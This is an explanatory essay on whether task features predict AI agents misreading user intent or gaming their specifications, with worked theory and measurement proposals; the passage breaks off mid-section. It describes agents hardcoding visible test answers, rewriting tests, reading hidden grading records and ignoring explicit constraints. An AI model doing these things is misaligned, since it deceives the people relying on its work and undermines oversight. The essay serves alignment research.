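# Which Task Features Predict Misread Intent and Which Predict Specification Gaming in AI Systems

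## Two ways an AI system can miss what a person wanted

People increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other software in a loop. An agent can fail by acting on a misunderstanding of what the person wanted. It can also fail by producing something that passes the person's check without doing the work the check was meant to confirm, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. If a task feature known before the agent starts could predict which failure to expect, developers would know where to add explanation and where to add better checks.

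A developer might tell an agent to delete "the old branch" of a code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and a repository may hold several old ones, so the agent might delete one that looks stale but is the wrong one. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark around such mistakes. Its 69 families of software-operations tasks include deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. Some instructions give the full, unique name of the object to act on, while others use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates. The agents could use the tools well enough, but when an instruction was vague, they inferred a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it, although they could have asked.

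Suppose the developer asks an agent to make a failing set of tests pass. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the output with a stored answer. The agent reads the stored answers and writes a program that returns them for those inputs. Every test passes, but the program is useless for any other input. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents this opportunity on 154 hard programming problems by putting the problem statement, most of the test cases and the testing script in a directory that the agent could read and edit. It held back the other tests, because a program that merely repeats the visible answers will usually fail on new ones. Some agents did hardcode answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the same behaviour as "visible-test overfitting", meaning code that branches on a test's sample inputs, file paths or expected strings. *SpecBench* (2026)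 warns that when agents build large systems with little human involvement, the test suite is the only oversight left.

Both agents' actions fit the wording of their instructions. The deleted branch was old, and the tests do pass. But the cases differ in their remedy. Ji and colleagues found that naming the target exactly removes most wrong-target errors. The programming problems already fully described what the program should do, and a longer description would not change which programs pass the tests.

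### Intent, specification and proxy

*Intent* is what the person who set the task would accept as completing it, including requirements they did not state. The *specification* is the explicit statement of the task, which can be an instruction, a test suite, a scoring rule or a reward function (the formula that scores a system during training). A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended outcome, such as the number of passing tests in place of working software.

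Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gaps between three kinds of specification with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer can write down as a proxy for this, which encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is the robot's behaviour in use. A designer who inspects only the formula's output may never notice that the revealed specification differs from the ideal one.

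The standard definition of *specification gaming*, or gaming for short, is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) breaks this into two conditions. The action must be one that the developers or users did not intend, and it must score highly on some evaluation function, so gaming can occur only where there is a score of some kind.

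"Reward hacking" is a looser term, and the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that it covers. In the first, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the developers did not want, such as flattery learned from a scoring model that scores it highly. The proxy is the reward function, and the intent is the developers'. In the second, a finished model cheats on a task that a user has described to it, as in the hardcoded tests. Here the proxy is a check that the model knows about, and the intent is the user's. The first often leads to the second, but training a model on documents about reward hacking can also induce the second. Both count as gaming, but a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

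An AI system *misreads intent* when it acts on a wrong belief about what the person wanted. "Belief" here means only the interpretation that guides the system's actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, gives a mild example. A developer asked whether a web page could have pagination. The agent built infinite scrolling and called it pagination, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

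Misreadings often begin with *underspecification*, where an instruction leaves several materially different actions open. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps by what they concern (the goal, the context or the constraints) and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. A gap does not always lead to a misreading, because the agent may guess correctly or stop and ask. Asking leaves the task undone, but it is often the right thing to do.

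These definitions can overlap because they identify gaming by its result, a high score and a missed intent, and misreading by its cause. An agent that sincerely took "make the tests pass" to be the whole request, and so hardcoded the answers, would fit both. Telling such cases apart requires evidence of what the agent understood, which the score doesn't provide.

### Five outcomes for one instruction

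Two further failures look similar from outside. In a *constraint violation*, the system breaks an explicit instruction it was given, whatever the reason. In a *capability failure*, the system understands the task and attempts it honestly but does it wrong. Suppose a system is told to fix the date parser (the code that reads dates) so that its failing tests pass, and to leave the test files alone.

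| Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Success | Repairs the parser for dates in general, and leaves the test files as they were |
| Misreading intent | Finds two date parsers with failing tests, and repairs the one that the person had abandoned |
| Specification gaming | Makes the parser return the stored answers for the dates in the tests |
| Constraint violation | Repairs the parser properly, but rewrites a test file along the way |
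| Capability failure | Attempts a general repair of the right parser, and gets leap years wrong |

Constraint violations need their own row because an agent can break a rule it understood without improving its score. In one session studied by Tang and colleagues, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports ignoring explicit constraints as a separate measure. The model ignored them about as often as its predecessor did, although its overall alignment scores had improved.

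The word "explicit" matters when interpreting results from other studies. Huang and colleagues score task completion separately from compliance with the constraints, and they check the full list of constraints even in versions of the task that leave some out. An agent can therefore be marked down for breaking a rule it was never given, which isn't disobedience. If the person would have objected, the agent misread what they wanted, or perhaps was just unlucky.

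Capability failures are easier to recognise, at least in clear cases. In the developer sessions, an agent asked to write more tests added one that expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936. Gabor and colleagues label some programs "legitimate but incorrect". They also found ambiguous programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed guess for large ones. These could be a shortcut to pass the tests or the best the agent could manage, and they were classed as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Some of the hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests, so they were attempts at gaming that did not score well.

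A real episode can fit more than one row. An AI system that rewrites a test to make it pass after being told to leave the tests alone is both gaming the specification and violating a constraint. Tang and colleagues let annotators attach several labels to an episode, and about 30% of episodes received more than one.

### Human preferences and automatic checks in training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and the training process makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Much of the later evidence depends on what does the scoring.

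In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is based on people's preferences. People pick the better of two outputs, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer and can score far more outputs than anyone could read. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. The method is still in use. Anthropic reports in its system card that it engages crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection".

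Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judgement with a program. The program runs tests on code, or compares a mathematics answer with the known one, and returns a score. This method is cheap to run, but it works only where a program can check the result. Developers also combine the two methods. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They note that these models were all trained with verifiable rewards on data that included mathematics and code, and that some were also trained against reward models on a broader set of tasks.

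Each method optimises a proxy. With verifiable rewards, the proxy is whatever the checker tests, so a system can game it by exploiting what the checker leaves out. With a reward model, the proxy is predicted human approval, which goes wrong when the human judges are mistaken or when the reward model generalises badly from their choices. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Human scoring therefore does not rule out gaming, even for a goal that is hard to write down.

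### The hypothesis

*Human context density* is a proposed measure of how much a task's correct outcome depends on human knowledge, conventions or purposes missing from its specification. Deleting "the old branch" has high density because which branch to delete depends on what the team remembers. Sorting a list of numbers has almost none. *Verifiability* is how well a program can check whether a task succeeded, and it is high for sorting.

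The hypothesis is that tasks dense in human context mostly produce misreadings, while tasks with a clean, checkable objective mostly produce gaming. More precisely, among attempts that end in one of these failures, the share of misreadings rises with the density of human context. A stronger version adds that a density score, assigned to a new task before any agent attempts it, predicts which failure will occur.

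This claim is only about the mix of failures, not how often they occur. If 100 attempts at dense tasks produced 30 misreadings and 10 cases of gaming, while 100 attempts at clean tasks produced 2 misreadings and 6 cases of gaming, gaming would be more common on the dense tasks. The hypothesis would still hold, because misreadings would make up 75% of the failures on dense tasks and 25% on clean ones. Someone deciding where to guard against gaming would also care about how often it occurs.

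The hypothesis could be false, partly because a task can be both dense and verifiable. Ji and colleagues give an agent vague instructions but write down the intended target and withhold it from the agent. A program can then check whether the right object changed, with no human or AI judge of the action. The instructions are dense for the agent, even though the evaluator can verify the result perfectly. "Clean" is also ambiguous, since a checkable objective can still be the wrong one. Gabor and colleagues saw far more hardcoding on a handful of problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The feature responsible may be *exploitability*, how easily a system can get a high score without producing the intended outcome, or simply the lack of an honest way to pass.

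Rudner and Toner say that the more complex a task is, the harder it is to find a good proxy for it, which is a reason to expect the reverse pattern. If human context is part of what makes a task complex, dense tasks should have worse proxies and more gaming. In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, for example, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and it can raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers.

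So the hypothesis is a conjecture, and human context density has no standard measure. The closest existing tools are scales that work within a single task. Ji and colleagues use four levels of certainty about the target, and Huang and colleagues write six incomplete variants of each complete task. With either scale, a researcher can say that one version of a task leaves out more than another, but can't compare a sales report with a file-sorting job, which a prediction across tasks would require.

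Testing the conjecture requires a measure of the task feature and a way to classify failures. Raters have to assign the density score without knowing how the attempts turned out, or the outcomes will influence the score that is meant to predict them. The classification has to cover both kinds of failure in the same set of attempts, but current studies mostly look for one. The categories that Tang and colleagues developed for developer sessions include misread intent but not gaming, while those of Gabor and colleagues include hardcoding, a form of gaming, but not misread intent. Pooling the two studies would show misreadings in everyday work and gaming on programming puzzles, as the conjecture predicts, but that pattern would only reflect which failures each team set out to count.

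Even a complete set of categories would not be enough if the annotator saw only the final output. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on text versions of small test environments in which the agent sees one reward and a hidden measure tracks safety. The models, which had no training on the tasks, often scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden measure. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the task.

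## What theory predicts about when each failure occurs

An agent that misreads an instruction lacks information about what the person wants, whereas an agent that games a score may have that information but can score higher by doing something else. Theorists have mostly modelled the two problems separately, misreading as uncertainty and gaming as a flaw in incentives, and the two models predict failures on different tasks.

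### Misreading as uncertainty about intent

Suppose four branches fit the instruction to delete "the old branch". The agent can use the instruction, the branch names and the project's history to estimate the probability that each is the intended one, say 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases such probabilities on Bayes' rule. An intent is more probable if it was plausible beforehand and if a person who had it would be likely to phrase the request this way. Nobody can list every possible intent, so a language model proposes a handful and scores how well each fits the conversation.

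If the agent picks the most likely branch, it will be wrong 45% of the time. Shannon entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Each probability p contributes −p log₂ p, for a total of 0.47 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.22 = 1.60 bits. Certainty would give 0 bits, and four equally likely branches would give 2. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which here would give 0.8, and uses the result to adjust how much a remotely operated robot does on its own. Entropy can differ even when the error rate is the same. Two candidates at 0.55 and 0.45 have only 0.99 bits of entropy, but the best guess still fails 45% of the time.

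If the probabilities are accurate, no agent with the same information can get its error rate below 45% by guessing, however good its model is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Value of Information* about a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget and the departure time. A worse model can have a higher error rate, and it can be confident in the wrong interpretation, with the entropy of its belief close to zero. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor measure of human context density. A better measure is the uncertainty that a competent reader would still have after seeing everything the agent sees.

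That uncertainty depends on the available context as well as the instruction. Suppose the agent finds a note in the project log that would be nine times as likely to exist if the first branch were intended. The probability of the first branch rises from 55% to about 92%, and the error rate falls to 8%, although the instruction has not changed.

An agent can be unsure what to do even when it knows what the user wants. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates this uncertainty from uncertainty about intent by listing plausible readings of the user's goal and predicting the agent's next action under each. The agent should ask the user if the predicted actions differ between readings, and check the world if it would still be unsure with the goal settled. For example, an agent may be certain that the developer means the branch merged last spring but not know which branch that was,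 which it can find out by reading the log. Misreading the log would be a capability failure rather than a misreading of the developer's intent.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether an agent's uncertainty leads to a misreading depends on whether it asks for clarification. Dong and colleagues apply the value of information, a standard idea from decision theory. It is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. The agent should ask when this difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

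Say that deleting the right branch saves the developer 10 minutes and deleting a wrong one costs 10 minutes of repair. Guessing is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 minute on average. With a question that settles the matter, the agent gains the full 10 minutes, less the developer's time for answering. The question is therefore worth asking if it takes the developer less than 9 minutes. In general, if the best guess is right with probability p, a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs c, then guessing yields pG − (1 − p)L and asking yields G − c. Asking is better when

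c < (1 − p)(G + L).

The formula applies when the answer is complete and guessing is better than doing nothing. If a wrong deletion wasted an hour, guessing would lose 21.5 minutes on average, so an agent that couldn't ask should leave all four branches alone. A question would then be worth up to 10 minutes, the whole value of the task.

Dong and colleagues say this trade-off depends on ambiguity, the risk of a wrong action and the burden on the user. When they tested an agent that estimates all three, it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping.

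A simpler rule would be to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this ignores whether the answers would change what the agent does. Asking why the developer wants to tidy the repository might reveal a lot about their plans without changing which branch to delete. The rule also ignores the chance that the user will correct a mistake unprompted. If the developer would notice a wrong deletion at once and need 3 minutes to undo it and name the right branch, acting first is worth 10 − 0.45 × 3 = 8.65 minutes, while asking a two-minute question first is worth only 8. The agent should therefore act, even though 45% of its first attempts will be misreadings. For the same ambiguity, theory thus predicts more misreadings where mistakes are easy to fix, and a raw count of misreadings will overstate the harm.

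Current agents do not follow this rule by default. On a household planning benchmark, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee fewer misreadings, because a model can use it to elaborate a guess.

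### Gaming as a gap between two scores

Gaming requires no uncertainty about intent. A simple model of it uses the *exploitation gap*, which is the score a system can get by exploiting the proxy minus the score it can get by honest work.

In a hypothetical hard programming problem, honest attempts pass 70% of the tests on average. A program that returns stored answers passes every test the agent can see and 10% of the hidden tests. If only visible tests count, this program scores 100%, which is 30 points above the honest average. If hidden tests make up a third of the score, it scores 70% (two thirds of 100% plus one third of 10%), the same as the honest average.

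How hard it is to pass the tests honestly matters as much as how weak the check is. If honest attempts passed 95% of the tests, the gap would be only 5 points even with every test visible. If the tests rejected valid answers, an honest program might score close to zero, and the gap would approach 100 points. This fits Gabor and colleagues' observation that hardcoding was concentrated on problems with faulty tests.

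A positive gap rewards gaming but doesn't guarantee it. The system must also find the exploit, and its training must have left it inclined to chase the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe that inclination with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Their agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. The agent gives weight 1 − λ to each unit of what the person values, and on measured aspects the evaluation's reward is added to this.

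Suppose a person values two aspects equally, passing the visible tests and working on other inputs, but only the first is measured. The quality of each aspect grows with the square root of effort, so returns diminish, and total value is highest when effort is split evenly. If the evaluation weights the tests just as the person does and λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the tests, and total value falls by about 5%. At λ = 0.9, it puts 99% there, and total value falls by about 23%. The model captures neglect better than deliberate cheating, because it assumes that more effort on a measured aspect improves that aspect, while in the hardcoding case effort improves only the score.

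Wang and Huang also argue that the problem worsens as agents get more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 20 tools give 210. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool covers 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20. Many of the unchecked items may hardly matter, but their growing number is a reason to expect larger exploitation gaps in open-ended agent work than in a single written answer.

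### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest definition of a safe proxy. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and hackable otherwise. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would prefer the second. If it earns rewards for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

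The second result holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act randomly, the proxy can give a higher score to the worse behaviour. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a lower proxy score of 0.9, but a higher true value of 1.9.

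Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the system can choose any policy, meaning any rule for selecting actions, including random ones. Except for rewards that give every policy the same value, the only unhackable proxy is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Small changes in those frequencies can increase something the proxy rewards while reducing something it omits. The result still holds when considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that involve almost no randomness.

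Safe proxies do exist if the system must choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that theorem to exclude lists whose policies differ along only one dimension. It also derives the impossibility result from a broader theory that covers errors in a system's model of the world.

Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, for both clean and dense tasks, so this definition can't predict which tasks systems will game. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Under their definition, a proxy for dishwashing is hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes but solve climate change, even though a dishwashing agent is unlikely to find that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback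 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what developers worry about, but whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the reference policy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means reducing another. In the paper's example, a content platform values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers include only the first two in the proxy objective because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100.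 If all four start at 5, the total value is 20 and the proxy is 10. If the system then puts all its resources into the two measured attributes, each rises to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises to 14.1, while the total value falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem does not assume a floor at zero. They prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, under two conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. The theorem concerns optimisation without limit, and in their simulated example true value rises before it falls. They describe two remedies,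 in which the robot holds the unmentioned attributes constant or the person revises the proxy at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at that point.

Besides omitting something that matters, a proxy can fail by rewarding a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy is almost correct but gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step. Reaching the real goal earns a far larger reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an unrewarding state, so staying at the intermediate step forever gives a higher average reward.

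These results are another reason to expect gaming on dense tasks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer leaves attributes that people value out of the specification. Missing context can therefore cause gaming as well as misreading, if someone scores the task and a system optimises the score.

### Rewarding only what is measured

Economists reached a similar conclusion about human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the skills on the test. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, one in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, which is very close to hardcoding.

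Their formal example is a home-improvement contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor ignores detail. A bonus for punctuality makes every hour spent on punctuality worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all the effort into punctuality and the homeowner gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

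The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, and that effort on one task competes directly with effort on the other. An AI system doesn't earn a wage, but the argument applies to any agent whose effort follows the reward. The nearest counterpart to a fixed wage would be to leave a partial test out of the training reward and rely on what the model already does well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. By this account, the risk of gaming is highest in tasks that have both a measured and an unmeasured part, as many ordinary software tasks do.

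### Treating the score as evidence

A system could also treat its score as a clue to what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, and she forgets to mention it. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through lava.

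The alternative assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The robot then infers which true objectives would have led her to write this reward for those situations. Since none of them included lava, an objective that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot is therefore uncertain about lava, and because it plans for the worst plausible objective, it drives around it. A listener reasons similarly when they hear "some of the apples are red" and infer that not all of them are.

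The same method reduced gaming in simulations. The robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but on the test maps, one sensor read certain squares as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that took its reward literally went to those squares when they were closer, while a robot that inferred the intended objective preferred a target on which both sensors agreed. However, a robot this cautious will also avoid good things that nobody mentioned, such as a pot of gold. It can infer the true objective only if that objective, or something close to it, is among the possibilities it considers.

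Gaming is probably not always a failure to infer intent, so better inference is unlikely to cure both gaming and misread intent. Dragan (2024) explains why in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A decade ago, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room might not realise that its owner wanted to keep a house of cards standing. Google's Gemini model can now easily answer whether the owner would want that. The worry today is that a model can predict what people would object to, but developers have no reliable way to make those predictions the target of its training. They train on human feedback instead, and the resulting reward can differ from the model's own predictions of what people want. Inverse reward design would help only if the system were built to act on what it infers.

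### Two risks and four kinds of task

Misreading depends on how much uncertainty about intent remains and whether the agent resolves it by asking. Gaming depends on the exploitation gap and whether the system finds and pursues the exploit. A developer can change either risk without changing the other. For example, an agent might be told to delete "the old branch" and be graded by a check that only counts deleted branches. Giving the branch's full name removes the ambiguity, but the agent could still pass by deleting a different branch. A check on which branch was deleted would prevent that, though the agent could still misread an instruction that says only "the old branch". Tasks therefore vary along two separate scales, and high or low on each gives four combinations.

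| | Small exploitation gap | Large exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little uncertainty about intent | Sorting a list, with fresh random lists as the test. Most failures will be capability failures. | Writing a fully described program, with visible tests as the only score. Gaming is the main risk. |
| Much uncertainty about intent | Deleting "the old branch", with a hidden record of the right one as the test. Misreading is the main risk. | Making a video feed "better for users", with watch time as the score. Both failures are likely. |

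Under the hypothesis, tasks fall along a single line from the lower left of this table to the upper right. It would hold if most real tasks lay near that line, which is possible because people often make vague requests without any automatic score and write automatic tests for work they have described in detail. But some tasks fall in the other two cells, where the hypothesis predicts poorly.

The mix of failures can change substantially while density stays fixed. In the branch example, an agent that guesses a third of the time and asks otherwise will misread 15% of requests. If it also games the check on 5% of requests, misreadings make up 75% of these failures. If a new loophole raises gaming to 30% and the instruction stays equally ambiguous, the share of misreadings drops to 33%.

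The two scales are separate but can interact. If an agent can't ask for clarification and a hidden record determines the score, an honest guess earns full marks only 55% of the time. An agent that finds a way to read the record earns full marks every time, so ambiguity gives it a 45-point advantage. In such a task, human context density would predict gaming, because it lowers the score an honest agent can expect.

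### Is the hypothesis circular?

A logical objection to this idea is that gaming by definition misses the intent, so a gamed objective must have left out something that a person wanted. Every gamed task would then have a specification that lacked human context, and no truly clean task could be gamed. Skalse and colleagues' theorem seems to support this. They write that if the true reward is the whole of human values, the reward for a narrow task will "invariably be hackable". Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't in practice translate their intent completely into a formal objective. If they are right, "clean" can only mean checkable rather than complete.

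The best reply is that the two failures involve different kinds of omission. A programmer who writes ten tests doesn't state in them that the code should also work on an eleventh input, but any competent reader would know that it should, and the written descriptions in the problems that Gabor and colleagues used made it plain. The requirement is missing from the score, but there is hardly any uncertainty about intent. The developer who writes "the old branch" leaves out something that a competent reader can't recover. Human context density should count only omissions that a competent reader can't fill in. Otherwise it would count every unstated requirement, however obvious, and the objection would succeed.

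Researchers can measure density and exploitability separately. For density, they can give several competent outsiders the instruction and the available files, then ask what the person wants. More disagreement indicates higher density. For exploitability, they can ask the outsiders to find a result that would pass the check but that the person would still reject. The easier this is, the higher the exploitability. Neither rating uses the agent's behaviour, so the hypothesis can be refuted if the ratings do not predict when each failure occurs.

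This reply takes "clean" to mean only checkable, which removes the logical reason to expect gaming on clean tasks, because a checkable task can have a check that is very hard to fool. The hypothesis then needs a further empirical claim, that the checks people write for such tasks usually leave a gap worth exploiting.

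## Measuring how much a task depends on human context

Attempts to sort tasks by how much they leave open are much older than language models. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem: (1) a machine can apply a definite test to any proposed solution; (2) the solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between; (3) it can represent the moves that connect those states; (4) it can represent any knowledge it gains on the way; (5) if it acts on the physical world, its model of that world is accurate; and (6) all this takes a practical amount of computation. The more of these features a problem lacks, the more ill structured it is.

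An architect who designs an original house starts with almost none of the requirements. The client names a budget and a number of rooms, but these don't settle whether to build in wood or concrete, or what would count as a good design. The architect fills in other requirements from memory and handbooks along the way. When planning the heating, for example, the architect considers what indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. The job as a whole remains ill structured, even though each small step becomes a fairly well-structured problem.

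Simon thought ill structured problems couldn't be formally defined, because how structured a problem is depends on what the solver knows and can compute. Human context density also depends on the reader, so any score for it describes a task together with a reader. But density counts only what a competent reader can't fill in. An architect can look up the coldest expected temperature, but not the client's plan for a parent to move in next year. Simon counts the search for a proof in formal logic as ill structured for some solvers, although it doesn't depend on anyone's unstated wishes.

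In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science, partly because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. More information does not resolve this difficulty. Two planners who know every relevant fact about a town may still disagree about where a new road should go. A density measure has to distinguish this kind of disagreement from disagreement caused by missing information.

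### Disagreement before and after context

One way to separate the effect of missing context from differences in judgment is to ask the same people twice, before and after they see the context. Suppose ten engineers from outside a team read an instruction to clean up the team's shared repository, and each chooses one of four lists of branches to delete. Five choose the first list, three the second, and one each the third and fourth. Of the 45 possible pairs of engineers, 32 (71%) disagree. The engineers then read the team's notes and messages, and nine choose the same list, so 9 pairs (20%) disagree. The drop of 51 points estimates how much the missing context mattered. The remaining 20% reflects differences in judgment, or context that the notes also lack.

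All ten engineers might agree on the stalest branches when the team wanted something else, so the researcher should also ask whoever gave the instruction which lists they would accept. The researcher can then count how many outsiders chose one of those lists before and after reading the notes.

The closest published evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared people with and without context on a handful of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the engineers who maintain the code. When both groups graded finished solutions, the maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88–91%, and the contractors' at 50–60%.

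The effect of familiarity is clearly large, but this comparison can't show how much of it concerns intent. The two groups were different people, and the contractors often lacked ordinary technical knowledge, such as what a particular data tool was for. AI models, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. The models failed all 30 attempts at the issue maintainers found simplest, which was to add short comments to ten files.

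The agent under test can't replace these raters. In another METR task, GPT-4o, an older model, interpreted a request for the tallest building in the world in 1972 as asking for the tallest one completed that year, which is not how most people would read it.

### Ratings of messiness

Asking ten people twice about every task is expensive. Kwa and colleagues tried a cheaper approach on METR's hundred or so longer tasks in software and machine learning. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 "messiness" factors and scored it by the number present. The factors include whether the task comes from real life, uses up a limited resource, takes place in a changing environment, or allows an irreversible mistake. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

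Messier tasks were harder for AI agents. After controlling for how long a task takes a person, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article critical of METR's headline results, points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. However, success rates improved similarly in both halves. On tasks that take people less than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025.

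Messiness is a poor substitute for human context density. A limit on guesses makes a task messier, but it doesn't make the person's intent any less clear. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for current models, so the scale partly measures difficulty by design. A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that misread the request from one that gamed the score or lacked the skill.

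The method may be more useful than the scale. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* placed a newer model, GPT-5.4, inside the environment of each METR task and had it score about 25 yes-or-no factors. A model could similarly rate thousands of tasks for density before any agent attempts them. But it may share the agent's blind spots. A model that takes "the old branch" to mean the stalest one will rate the instruction as clear. Researchers would need to check a sample of its ratings against the judgments of people who know what the team meant.

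### What programs and written criteria fail to capture

A third approach is to measure how much of people's judgment of finished work can be written down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing human judgments of them. About 16 million of these judgments are individual decisions, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement. The data yielded 42 prediction tasks covering code, mathematics, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. Examples include predicting whether maintainers merged a code change, whether a paper won a prize, or whether readers voted for a story.

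Spangher and colleagues divide the preference for a text into four parts:

preference = V + A + T + ε

V is what a program can check. A is what a language model judge can also assess using written criteria. T is what people share but neither programs nor written criteria capture. ε is noise and personal taste. For an academic paper, V might include whether the experiments are reproducible, A whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and T how elegant its presentation is.

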